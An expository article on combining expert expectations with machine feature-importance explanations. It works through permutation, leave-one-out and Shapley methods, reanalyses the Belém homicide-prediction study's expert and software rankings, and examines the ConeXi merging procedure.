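# Combining expert expectations with machine explanations of black-box models

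## What a collaborative explanation is made of

A collaborative explanation describes how a predictive model works by combining what explanation software reports about the model with what human experts said beforehand they expected to matter to its predictions. Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, proposed this kind of explanation for a model that predicts homicides in the Brazilian city of Belém.

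A collaborative explanation is needed when a model predicts well but its users cannot see why. Suppose a police department receives a monthly list of neighbourhoods where a model predicts a homicide, and the list is right more often than not. The officers who act on it have worked in those neighbourhoods for years and have firm views about what leads to a killing. They cannot tell from the list alone whether the model relies on the same factors or on a quirk in how the data were recorded.

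### Black boxes, features and rankings

A feature is an input variable of a model, such as the number of threats that residents reported in a neighbourhood in a month. With some models, a reader can trace how the features lead to the output. A small decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and logistic regression attaches one weight to each feature. With a black-box model, nobody can trace the output back to the features in this way. A common example is the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, often a hundred or more. Nobody can follow all the trees together, although a patient reader could follow any single one. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues point out that models of this family perform well on tabular data but are used less in sensitive fields such as health and safety because they are opaque.

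An explanation method is software that reports how a trained model depends on its features. Its explanations can be local or global, a distinction that *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* (Finzel, 2025) illustrates with digital pathology. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example by showing which cells in a patient's tissue sample led the model to report a severe tumour. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all samples.

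Collaborative explanations of the Belém kind use feature rankings as global explanations, listing the features by how much they matter to the model as a whole. A ranking is less detailed than a table of scores, but people can compare rankings where they cannot compare scores. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use local explanation methods at work. All but one said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, and 21 said that the set of top features was the most critical thing they took from an explanation. An expert can also write down a ranking, but could hardly give scores to two decimal places.

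### Three ways to compute a ranking

The invented table below covers six neighbourhoods in one month.

| Neighbourhood | Threats | Assaults | Robberies | Homicide next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | few | few | few | no |
| B | few | few | many | no |
| C | some | some | few | no |
| D | some | some | many | yes |
| E | many | many | few | yes |
| F | many | many | many | yes |

Suppose that a model trained on these rows follows a simple rule: predict a homicide where there are many threats, and also where there are some threats and many robberies. It gets all six right. It makes no use of assaults, which rise and fall exactly with threats and so have nothing to add. A rule this short is no black box, of course, but that allows a reader to check each explanation against what the model does. (In practice an analyst would measure accuracy on fresh data; here the six rows serve for both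 training and testing.)

The method that takes the least work is to shuffle the values in one column at random, leave the model and the other columns unchanged, and measure how far accuracy falls. Shuffling robberies can cause errors only in C and D, the two places where the rule uses that column, and each comes out wrong half the time. That averages one error in six, so accuracy falls by 0.17. Shuffling threats lowers accuracy by 0.44. Shuffling assaults has no effect, because the model ignores them. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page from a widely used Python library, describes repeating the shuffle to see how much the score varies, and warns that the score shows a feature's importance to one particular model, not its intrinsic predictive value.

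Shuffling produces rows that never occur in real data, such as a neighbourhood with many threats and few assaults. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show how this can make irrelevant features seem important. They trained a linear model on data that included two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome. The model learned the term 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂, which stays close to zero as long as the two features have similar values. Shuffling made their values differ, which increased the model's errors, so both features scored as important.

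A second method is to delete the column, train a new model on the remaining columns, and compare its accuracy with the original's. Without robberies, C and D look the same, although one had a homicide and the other did not, so any new model must get one of them wrong, and accuracy falls by 0.17, as before. Deleting threats doesn't lower accuracy, because the new model uses assaults instead, and deleting assaults doesn't lower it either. The textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* gives a less artificial example, a model of daily bicycle rentals in which temperature was one of the two most important features. When the analyst added an exact copy of the temperature column, the scores of both columns dropped almost to zero. The method is also slow, since it needs one training run per feature, and its scores depend partly on the learning algorithm, because each score compares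 two different models.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on them the method SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the features. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) offers a helpful picture: the features enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for what it adds to the contributions of those already inside. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In symbols, for feature *i* out of a set *F*,

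$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v*(*S*) is the model's average output over the cases that share the known values of the features in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

For neighbourhood F, a predicted homicide counts as 1 and no homicide as 0. Before any features are known, the best guess is the average prediction over the table, 0.5. Adding robberies first raises the guess to 0.67, the average over the three neighbourhoods with many robberies, so robberies are credited with 0.17. Adding threats next raises it to 1, so threats are credited with 0.33 and assaults with nothing. If threats are added first, they are credited with the whole 0.5. Averaged over all six orders, threats and assaults contribute 0.22 each and robberies 0.06, which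 add up to the gap between the average guess of 0.5 and the prediction of 1. Lundberg and Lee require contributions to add up in this way. The explanation is local, and in neighbourhood D robberies contribute 0.39 of the 0.5. To obtain a global ranking, the analyst averages the absolute size of each feature's contribution over all rows.

| Feature | Shuffling: fall in accuracy | Removal and retraining: fall in accuracy | Shapley values: average size of contribution |
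|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.44 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Assaults | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Robberies | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Robberies rank second by shuffling, first by removal and last by Shapley values. All three rankings are correct, because the methods measure different things. Shuffling a column measures how heavily this one model relies on it. Removing the column and retraining shows whether a model could do without it, given the other columns. Shapley values spread the credit for a prediction over every feature that carries the relevant information, so assaults get as much credit as threats even though the model never uses assaults. (Many programs simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent, as Lundberg and Lee allow. Assaults then get no credit, and the order is the same as for shuffling.) SHAP also does not use the true outcomes. If a clerk had entered every homicide in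 the last column wrongly after the model was trained, the Shapley values would stay the same, but both accuracy scores would change.

The choice among these depends on the analyst's purpose. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with a model built on several biomarkers. She may want to know which of them are associated with the disease or whether she can skip measuring one, and no single importance score can answer both questions. The choice also depends on how much computation each method needs. The exact Shapley sum runs over every subset of the features, some 34 billion for a model with 35 features like the one in Belém, so practical programs approximate it or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are far more complicated than removal, take far more computation, and offer little beyond it. But it addresses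 what matters in the process that generated the data, and an analyst auditing one finished model has a different need.

### What the expert expects

An expert expectation is an expert's own account of what should matter to the model, given before she has seen any machine explanation. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues call it an "expectation of interpretation". In their description, the expert reviews the model's features and accuracy, considers each feature in light of what she knows about the problem, and records the explanation she would find most consistent with that knowledge, for instance as a ranking. Elicitation is the procedure for drawing out and recording this expectation. In the invented case, a detective might rank assaults first, because she has seen fights turn into killings, then threats, then robberies. She bases her list on what she knows about homicide and has not examined the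 model, so she may be wrong about the model even if she is right about homicide.

To avoid bias, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues want the expert to have had no contact with the machine's results beforehand. A detective who has just read a printout with threats at the top may well move threats up her own list, and the analyst then learns little if the two lists agree. The expert's list can also bias the analyst's choice of explanation method. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners choosing between methods mostly went by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their prior intuition. An analyst who already has the detective's list could likewise settle on Shapley values because they put assaults joint first. It therefore seems prudent to choose the explanation method before opening the experts' lists.

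### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness and plausibility are separate qualities of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reaches its prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose the detective is told that the model expects a homicide where assaults are frequent. This explanation is plausible because it fits her experience and all six rows of the table, but it is unfaithful because the model takes no account of assaults. If the two columns are no longer correlated, for example because the department changes its recording rules and the assault count collapses, she will wrongly expect the predictions to change.

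Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases where someone acts on an explanation believing it is faithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it. A reason that is persuasive but unfaithful to the model may be the worst outcome. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An expert's approval, or a close match between her ranking and the machine's, is therefore evidence only of plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) defines the usual computed measure of plausibility as the similarity between the features that people and software pick out. It cites a review of new explanation methods in which 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation relied on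 plausibility, more than on any other criterion.

To assess whether an explanation is faithful, even one produced by software, an analyst has to test the model, for example by erasing the features the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes assessing faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they propose describing faithfulness in degrees. The shuffling column above comes closest to describing the rule in the example, but even it omits that robberies count only where there are some threats.

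Opinions differ on what an analyst should do with the two sources. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues would merge them, so that the experts take part in the explanation and their knowledge complements what the software reports. Others would compare the two lists and have the experts and the model's developers investigate each difference. Those who would keep expectations out of the explanation can cite *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, which argues that people and machines decide differently, so a human explanation cannot serve as the standard for a machine's.

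## The homicide-prediction study and what its rankings show

The Belém study appeared in two versions with different conclusions about whether the experts agreed. In *Black Box Model Explanations and the Human Interpretability Expectations*, Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and Alves (2022) counted the features that the experts' lists had in common and found the experts "minimally aligned". In their July 2024 revision, they compared the order of the features and found almost no agreement. Both versions are preprints. The revision prints all six experts' lists, so readers can check both conclusions.

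### The model

Ribeiro, Meneses and colleagues had built the model earlier, from police reports registered in Belém between 2016 and 2018. They removed duplicate reports and left out the city's islands and rural areas, where the records were inconsistent. Then they counted each type of crime by neighbourhood and month, which gave 2,004 rows. Each row has 35 features, which are the month and the counts for 34 types of crime, including homicide. The model predicts whether at least one homicide will follow in the next month.

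A public-security specialist had chosen the 34 crime types, keeping only those they judged to be directly or indirectly linked to homicide. Expert judgement therefore shaped the model before anyone asked experts what they expected.

A random forest was the most accurate of the eleven algorithms that Ribeiro Filho and colleagues tried, at 0.76. Logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, reached 0.74. That gap is small compared with the variation in the forest's own accuracy, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.81 depending on which seventh of the data they held back for testing. They prefer the forest because they think a matter as sensitive as homicide needs the most accurate model. On these figures, though, a police department could have used the readable model with little or no loss of accuracy, so the case for explaining a black box in Belém is weaker than the general case.

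The explanations concern a single forest, which the researchers trained on six sevenths of the data and tested on the rest. They chose that split because the forest's test accuracy, 0.74, was close to the average.

### Six methods and six experts

Six software packages each ranked all 35 features. Eli5 and Dalex shuffle columns, Lofo removes a column and retrains the model, and SHAP computes Shapley values, so these four cover the three approaches described above. Skater also changes one feature at a time, but measures the change in the predictions with a quantity from information theory. CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility) comes from decision theory and measures how far the output can move as one feature varies. Features that a package scored equally are listed in alphabetical order.

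The state's office for criminal intelligence named the six experts, who included military police officers, managers in the security administration, and staff who worked with crime statistics. Each expert opened a web page with some background on the model and the names of the 35 features, and was asked to pick the ten crimes most related to homicide and drag them into a queue, with the most important first. The study used ten because that seemed to be the most a person could sensibly order. The experts were asked about homicide, not about the model, which matters to people who want to keep expectations out of explanations.

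The experts' lists are below, with 1 marking the most important feature. The last column shows how many methods ranked the feature in their top ten.

| Feature | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 7 | 10 | – | 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Robbery | 4 | 3 | 8 | – | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Homicide | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Bodily injury | – | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
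| Attempted murder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Drug trafficking | – | 7 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Rape | 9 | 5 | 4 | – | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Month | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Fight | – | – | – | 2 | – | 7 | 3 |
| Missing person | 6 | – | – | – | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Vehicle theft | 5 | 4 | 9 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Family conflict | – | – | 2 | 5 | – | – | 1 |
| Conflict between neighbours | 8 | – | – | 6 | 5 | – | 1 |
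| Physical aggression | 10 | 9 | – | 3 | – | 6 | 0 |
| Marital conflict | – | – | 1 | 7 | – | – | 0 |
| Rape of a vulnerable person | – | 6 | 5 | – | 9 | – | 0 |

(The revision prints "Assault" where this table has "Robbery". The experts' form had no entry called assault, and robbery is the only item on it that fits.)

### Counting shared features

In 2022 Ribeiro Filho and colleagues considered rank correlations but rejected them, reasoning that cutting every list to ten features loses data in some comparisons. Instead, they counted how many features each pair of lists shared, ignoring order. Any two experts shared between five and eight features, 6.73 on average.

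Two lists of ten features drawn at random from the 35 would share about 2.9 on average (10 × 10 / 35, calculated here). The experts share more than twice that many.

| Pair of top-ten lists | Average shared, 2022 version | Average shared, 2024 lists (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 6.73 | 6.73 |
| Two methods | 6.07 | 5.53 |
| An expert and a method | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| Two random lists | 2.86 | 2.86 |

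The experts' average and the 16 features they named between them are the same in both versions, which suggests that the researchers kept the original lists and reran only the software. The experts' lists overlap with the methods' lists more than chance would produce, but less than the lists within either group overlap with each other. Random lists are a weak baseline, though. Two people without any expertise would also agree more than random lists do, because both would pick threats before noise pollution as a predictor of homicide.

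In 2022 the authors interpreted the figure of 4.03 as more disagreement than agreement, but then used a pooled count instead. They put every feature that any expert listed into one set and every feature in any method's top ten into another, then counted how many of the experts' features were also in the methods' set. In 2022, 13 of the 16 were. In the revision, the methods' set shrank from 24 features to 21 and included 12 of the experts' 16, which the authors report as 75% of expectations met.

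Choosing features at random would produce a percentage nearly as high as that one. Two sets of 16 and 21 features drawn at random from the 35 would share 9.6 on average, and 12 or more about 9% of the time (calculated here). For the 2022 sets, the average would be 11.0, and they would share 13 or more about 13% of the time.

Pooling also raises the share of expectations met when the methods disagree. Six methods with identical top tens would contribute only ten features and could meet at most 10 of the 16 expectations (63%). Six methods that picked features at random would together name about 30 different features and meet about 87% of the expectations (calculated here). The reported 75% falls between these two figures, so a higher figure would not have been a better result.

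An expectation counted as met if even one method ranked the feature in its top ten. All six experts listed attempted murder, but none of the methods did in 2022, so it counted as unmet. In the revision, Lofo ranked it second, and it counted as met although the other five packages still left it out. The average of 4.28 shared features, or 43% of an expert's list, is a fairer summary of how that list compares with one package's output.

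### Comparing the order

For the revision, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues returned to Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. To compare two experts, they kept only the features that both had listed. To compare a method with an expert, they kept the expert's ten features, and to compare two methods, they kept all 35.

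The calculation can be done by hand. For example, the revision reports −0.70 for experts 1 and 4, the strongest disagreement between any two experts. Only five features are on both lists. Renumbering them from 1 to 5 in each expert's order gives the following ranks.

| Feature | Expert 1 | Expert 4 | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Attempted murder | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
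| Threat | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Conflict between neighbours | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Physical aggression | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 34. With *n* = 5 features,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 34}{5 \times 24} = -0.70$$

This result uses only half of each list, leaving out expert 1's first choice, the month, and expert 4's second choice, fights. The five features it does use can be ordered in only 120 ways, and 28 of those give a correlation of 0.70 or stronger, positive or negative. Two people ordering the features at random would therefore agree or disagree this strongly 23% of the time (calculated here).

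The revision reports an average correlation of 0.04 across all fifteen pairs of experts, and no correlation above 0.4 between any two methods. It concludes that even experts find the model hard to interpret, and that the model itself is "difficult to explain", since methods would agree on an easier one. The second conclusion is doubtful whatever the correlations are, because methods can also disagree about a simple model. In the six-neighbourhood example above, three methods gave three different orders for a rule that fits in one sentence.

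### Correlations that do not match the lists

The −0.70 follows from the printed lists, but several other correlations in the revision do not. Experts 2 and 4 share six features. Expert 2 ranks them in the order homicide, attempted murder, drug trafficking, bodily injury, physical aggression, threat, and expert 4 ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Their correlation is therefore −1.00, but the revision gives −0.70 as the lowest value for any pair. Experts 4 and 5 also rank their six shared features in exactly opposite orders.

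The figures for the methods have the same problem. Eli5 and Skater rank the same ten features highest, in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 over those ten (calculated here). The reported correlation between their full rankings is 0.4 or less. For that to be true, their rankings of the other 25 features would have to correlate at −0.64 or below, which is hard to believe when they agree so closely on the top ten.

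The revision reports a significant positive correlation between CIU's ranking and expert 2's, which it describes as strong, but the rankings make this impossible. The correlation is part of the revision's case that CIU best met the experts' expectations. CIU ranks threats first, and expert 2 ranks them last. Only four of expert 2's ten features are in CIU's top ten, so the printed table does not show how CIU orders the other six. Even in the order most favourable to agreement, the correlation would be at most 0.28 (calculated here).

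The likely cause is that the calculation used the names of the crimes instead of their positions. A Spearman routine that receives two lists of words can sort the words alphabetically, number them in that order, and correlate the two lists' numbers position by position, so the result depends on spelling. For the seven features that experts 3 and 5 share, the correct value is −0.57, but the revision reports −0.68. In Portuguese, expert 3's order is *lesão corporal*, *estupro*, *estupro de vulnerável*, *tentativa de homicídio*, *homicídio*, *roubo*, *tráfico de drogas*, which becomes 4, 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 7 when numbered alphabetically. Expert 5's order becomes 3, 6, 7, 5, 4, 1, 2, and the two sequences correlate at −0.68.

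Applied to all fifteen pairs of experts, the same procedure gives an average of 0.04, which matches the published figure (calculated for this report). It also gives −0.70 for experts 1 and 4, where the right and wrong calculations produce the same result, and 0.89 for both pairs that the revision describes as agreeing very strongly. For one of these pairs the revision prints 0.99, a value that seven features cannot produce. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues describe no such procedure, and the Portuguese names used here are translated back from their English labels, so it remains an inference that they calculated the correlations this way. But so many matches are unlikely to be coincidence, which is reason not to rely on the revision's correlations until Ribeiro Filho and colleagues publish a recalculation.

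### What the experts' order looks like when recalculated

The lists themselves are unaffected, and the right correlations between the experts are easy to compute from them.

| | Expert 2 | Expert 5 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Expert 2 | | 0.57 | −0.26 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| Expert 5 | | | −0.57 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| Expert 3 | | | | 0.60 | −0.09 |
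| Expert 4 | | | | | 0.61 |

*(All values calculated here, from the features that both experts listed.)*

The average correlation is −0.11, close enough to the published 0.04 to support the same broad conclusion, that the experts as a group do not agree on the order. But experts 1, 2 and 5 agree with one another, and all nine of their correlations with experts 3, 4 and 6 are negative, a pattern not visible in the average.

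The groups differ in where they rank homicide and attempted murder. Experts 1, 2 and 5 put both in their top three. Experts 3, 4 and 6 put both in the lower half, and two of them put homicide last. The first group seems to have reasoned that earlier killings predict later ones. The second ranked marital conflict, threats or rape first, and perhaps took the question to be about what leads up to a homicide, in which case earlier homicides would hardly be an answer.

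Expert 4's list begins with threats, fights and physical aggression, and ends with drug trafficking, attempted murder and homicide. This could be a considered view about early warning signs, or it could be a ranking by severity entered in the wrong direction, which would explain the exact reversals between this list and those of experts 2 and 5. Reversing expert 4's list would move the average correlation from −0.11 to 0.09 (calculated here). The form, as Ribeiro Filho and colleagues describe it, recorded the order but not the reasons, so the data cannot show which explanation is right, though asking the expert could have. They attribute the weak agreement to differences in profession and experience, but do not report which expert had which profile, so readers cannot test that explanation either.

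The six lists are therefore similar in which features they include but not in how they order them. Experts 2 and 4 share six of ten features, twice what chance would give, but rank those six in exactly opposite orders. They are aligned by the 2022 measure and as far apart as possible by the 2024 measure. Both measures are right, because the experts largely agree about which crimes belong on a short list but disagree about which of them matter most. An analyst who only wants to know which features deserve attention can use the lists with some confidence. The lists don't provide a single expert ranking, though, and averaging them would hide two conflicting orders.

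The methods look more alike than the revision suggests. SHAP, Eli5, Dalex and Skater all rank threats first, with robbery and bodily injury in second and third place. The correlation between any two of these four, calculated here on the features that both include in their top tens, is between 0.81 and 1.00. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because they leave out the features on which the methods differ most. Lofo is the exception. Its top ten shares an average of only 3.2 features with those of the other five packages, hardly more than a random list would. Part of the difference may arise because Lofo measures the effect of removing a feature, and a forest that loses one crime count can often use another in its place.

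### Significance and confidence

The revision gives a p-value for each correlation, meaning the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two orders were unrelated. Researchers customarily call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. Six methods and six experts make 66 pairs, so about three would be significant by chance even if all the lists were unrelated (calculated here). Ribeiro Filho and colleagues report five significant correlations, between experts 1 and 2, experts 1 and 5, CIU and expert 1, CIU and expert 2, and Eli5 and Lofo, the last of which is negative. They do not correct for the number of tests. Even if the correlations had been right, five significant pairs, when about three are expected by chance, would be weak support for recommending CIU.

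The revision also gives what it calls a confidence interval for each correlation, computed as one minus the p-value. For experts 1 and 4, the p-value of 0.19 becomes 81% confidence. A confidence interval is actually a range of values for the correlation that are compatible with the data. With only five shared features, the usual approximation puts that range at roughly −0.98 to 0.5 (calculated here). The two experts might therefore hold nearly opposite views or moderately similar ones, and the 81% figure does not show this uncertainty.

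## The case for merging both into one ranking

Because their twelve lists disagree, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues combine them. Their procedure, ConeXi (short for Combining Explanations and Interpretations), combines feature rankings from software and experts into a single list, the merged ranking. It uses only each feature's position in the lists, so the errors in the revision's correlations do not affect it.

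### How ConeXi scores a feature

The analyst first chooses a cut-off *t*, the number of places in each ranking that will count. For each *k* from 1 to *t*, she counts the rankings that place a given feature at *k* or better. She adds up these counts, multiplies the sum by a weight, and does the same for every other feature. Sorting the features by score, highest first, gives the merged ranking. For a feature *a* and *r* rankings, the score is

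$$S_a = w_a \sum_{k=1}^{t} \sum_{j=1}^{r} p_{jk}(a)$$

where *p*ⱼₖ(*a*) is 1 if ranking *j* places *a* at *k* or better, and 0 otherwise. (The formula printed in the 2024 revision also sums over the features, which would give one total for the whole model. The version here follows the revision's worked example.)

In that example, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues merge three rankings of seven features, A to G, with a cut-off of four and all weights set to 1.

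| Feature | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| F | – | – | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

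All three rankings place A first, so it counts three times at every step and scores 12. B is second in two rankings and third in the other, so its counts are 0, 2, 3 and 3. F is on the merged list because one ranking places it fourth. E and G are left out because no ranking places them in its top four.

Each place counts again at every later step, so first place earns *t* points, second place earns *t* − 1, and so on down to one point for place *t*. ConeXi is therefore a Borda count (a voting rule that awards points by place on each ballot) limited to the top *t* places.

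### The merged homicide ranking

For the Belém model, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues merged the six experts' lists with the six methods' rankings, using a cut-off of ten and equal weights. Threats came out on top with 80 points out of a possible 120. Five methods and expert 4 rank threats first, so the count starts at 6 and stays there up to *k* = 4. Expert 6 has them fifth, Lofo sixth, experts 1 and 5 seventh, and expert 2 tenth, while expert 3 left them out. The ten counts are therefore

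$$6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 11 = 80$$

| Place | Feature | Score | Top tens that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat | 80 | 11 |
| 2 | Robbery | 76 | 10 |
| 3 | Homicide | 67 | 11 |
| 4 | Bodily injury | 60 | 9 |
| 5 | Attempted murder | 44 | 7 |
| 6 | Drug trafficking | 40 | 9 |
| 7 | Rape | 28 | 5 |
| 8 | Month | 27 | 4 |
| 9 | Fight | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | Missing person | 24 | 5 |

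The upper part of this list is fairly stable. With a cut-off of five instead of ten, the top ten features are the same and the first six keep their order (calculated here). The lower part is less stable. Traffic damage is eleventh with 23 points, and would have replaced missing persons in the top ten if expert 6 had ranked missing persons two places lower.

A cut-off of ten also gives the experts and the methods equal weight. Each top ten is worth 55 points, so the six experts contribute 330 points in total, as do the six methods. A higher cut-off would make the totals unequal, because the experts' lists stop at ten and the methods' rankings continue to 35.

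### Three modes and two kinds of weight

An analyst can use ConeXi in three ways. She can merge the methods' rankings with no human involvement, let a person adjust the result through weights, or add rankings made by experts, as the Belém study did. Only the last requires the experts to state their expectations in advance.

The weights changed between the two versions of the study. In 2022, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues attached a weight to each ranking, so that a user could give more influence to the experts or to a particular method. If a hospital had six methods but only two experts, a weight of 3 on each expert's ranking would give the two groups equal shares of the points. In the seven-feature example, a weight of 4 on the third ranking would put C ahead of B, by 15 points to 14, because that ranking places C above B.

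The 2024 revision assigns the weight to the feature and gives no reason for the change. A user can now promote or demote a feature regardless of its rankings. With a weight of 5, D would score 15 and come first in the example, although no ranking places it higher than third. In the Belém list, a weight of 3 would move rape from seventh place to first, with 84 points. But no weight can raise a score of zero, which ten of the 35 features in Belém have. Feature weights also cannot make up for having too few experts, since they apply to the total after the experts' and methods' points have been added.

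Both versions apply the weights at the end, when the user may already have seen the methods' rankings. A weight chosen at that stage is not an expert expectation in the sense used so far, because the machine's results may have influenced it. Fixing the weights in advance and publishing the unweighted ranking next to the weighted one would be safer. The Belém study avoided the problem by setting every weight to 1.

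### Why its proponents want to merge

Ribeiro Filho and colleagues begin their case for merging by arguing that no single explanation suits everyone involved with a model and none can serve as a universally correct baseline. They add, "However, there is a human expert." In *Explanations Based on Item Response Theory (eXirt)*, Ribeiro Filho, Cardoso and colleagues (2022) ask which explanation a user should trust when several methods differ. They responded by building another method, based on the statistical theory behind exam scoring. Its rankings differed from those of the six existing packages, so the user had one more candidate to choose from. Merging at least spares the analyst from having to choose one list. However, the merged list is not necessarily closer to the truth than the best of the lists that went into it, and without a standard nobody can tell which list is best.

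They also expect experts to contribute context that the data lack. For example, no explanation method ranks rape in its top ten, but five of the six experts list it, and it comes seventh in the merged ranking. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues do not question such choices, because the people who made them deal with violent crime daily. This kind of knowledge would be useful in Belém, where crime records may be unreliable. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues cite a survey that names Pará, the surrounding state, among nine Brazilian states with incomplete homicide data. The model's largest errors also cluster in particular neighbourhoods, which they suggest may reflect how certain police stations collect reports. An officer could tell an analyst which stations those are, which no explanation method can extract from the records. In ConeXi, though, the officer can only move a type of crime up or down a list,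 and has no direct way to report that one station's figures are unreliable.

A third reason to merge the rankings is that people may be more willing to accept the result. The revision concludes that explanation methods do not seem to be designed around their users, and that including an expert would make an explanation "more acceptable". This is plausible, because people are often more willing to use a procedure they helped design. However, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues did not test it, and they report no reactions to the merged list from the six experts or anyone else. Acceptance would be evidence that the list is plausible, but it would not show whether the list is faithful to the model.

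Finally, they expect the combination to provide "new inputs for discussions" about the setting in which the model is used. Developers could bring their methods closer to the way experts explain the problem, and experts could learn from features they had overlooked. Traffic damage could be one such feature, since five of the six methods have it in their top ten and no expert listed it. It may only indicate how busy a neighbourhood is, or it may point to something about homicide that the experts had not considered. Readers could not see this split from the merged score of 23 alone, because a feature with moderate support from everyone could have the same score, but they can see it in the study's chart, which prints the places from all twelve lists beside each total.

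Ribeiro Filho and colleagues acknowledge that their technique is limited to rankings. The packages they used can also explain single predictions or plot how the output changes with a feature, but ConeXi cannot include these results. It also cannot include an expert's reasons if they don't fit a ranking. For example, a detective who believes that robberies matter only where there are already threats cannot express this as a ranking, even if the model follows exactly that rule.

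### When averaging cancels errors

There is a further argument for merging, which the study only touches on when it compares the methods-only mode to an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. Suppose that each ranking places a feature at its true position plus some error. If some rankings place it too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel in the average. For *r* rankings whose errors have standard deviation σ and correlate with one another at ρ, the error of the average has the standard deviation

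$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{r}}$$

If twelve rankings have independent errors (ρ = 0), merging them reduces the typical error to 29% of a single ranking's. This takes very little work and doesn't require knowing which ranking is best.

The argument assumes that the rankings' errors are independent, or nearly so, and that all the rankings estimate the same thing. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the typical error of the average is still 74% of a single ranking's, and even an unlimited number of rankings would only reduce it to 71%. The second assumption fails if, for example, a feature is second in importance for homicide but tenth for the model, and half the lists estimate one position and half the other. Their average will be near six, which is wrong for both, and adding more lists of both kinds will only bring it closer to six.

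Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, examine both conditions for models that classify images. Their rankings order small patches of an image by their influence on the prediction. The theory behind voting rules such as the Borda count assumes that rankings arise independently, and that they scatter around a true ranking π* according to

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp[-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)]$$

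where *d* is the distance between two rankings and γ sets how tightly they cluster. A ranking thus becomes rapidly less probable the further it lies from the true one.

Xu and colleagues applied ten explanation methods to two types of neural network and four sets of images, and merged the results in two ways. The naive merge used all ten explanations, while the selective merge kept only as many of the leading ones as were needed for their distances from the merged ranking to follow the assumed pattern. To score an explanation, they masked the twenty patches it ranked highest and measured how this affected the model's classifications. Lower scores are better. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, one of the two networks, on everyday photographs and images of skin lesions.

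| Images | Best single explanation | Borda count, all ten | Borda count, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

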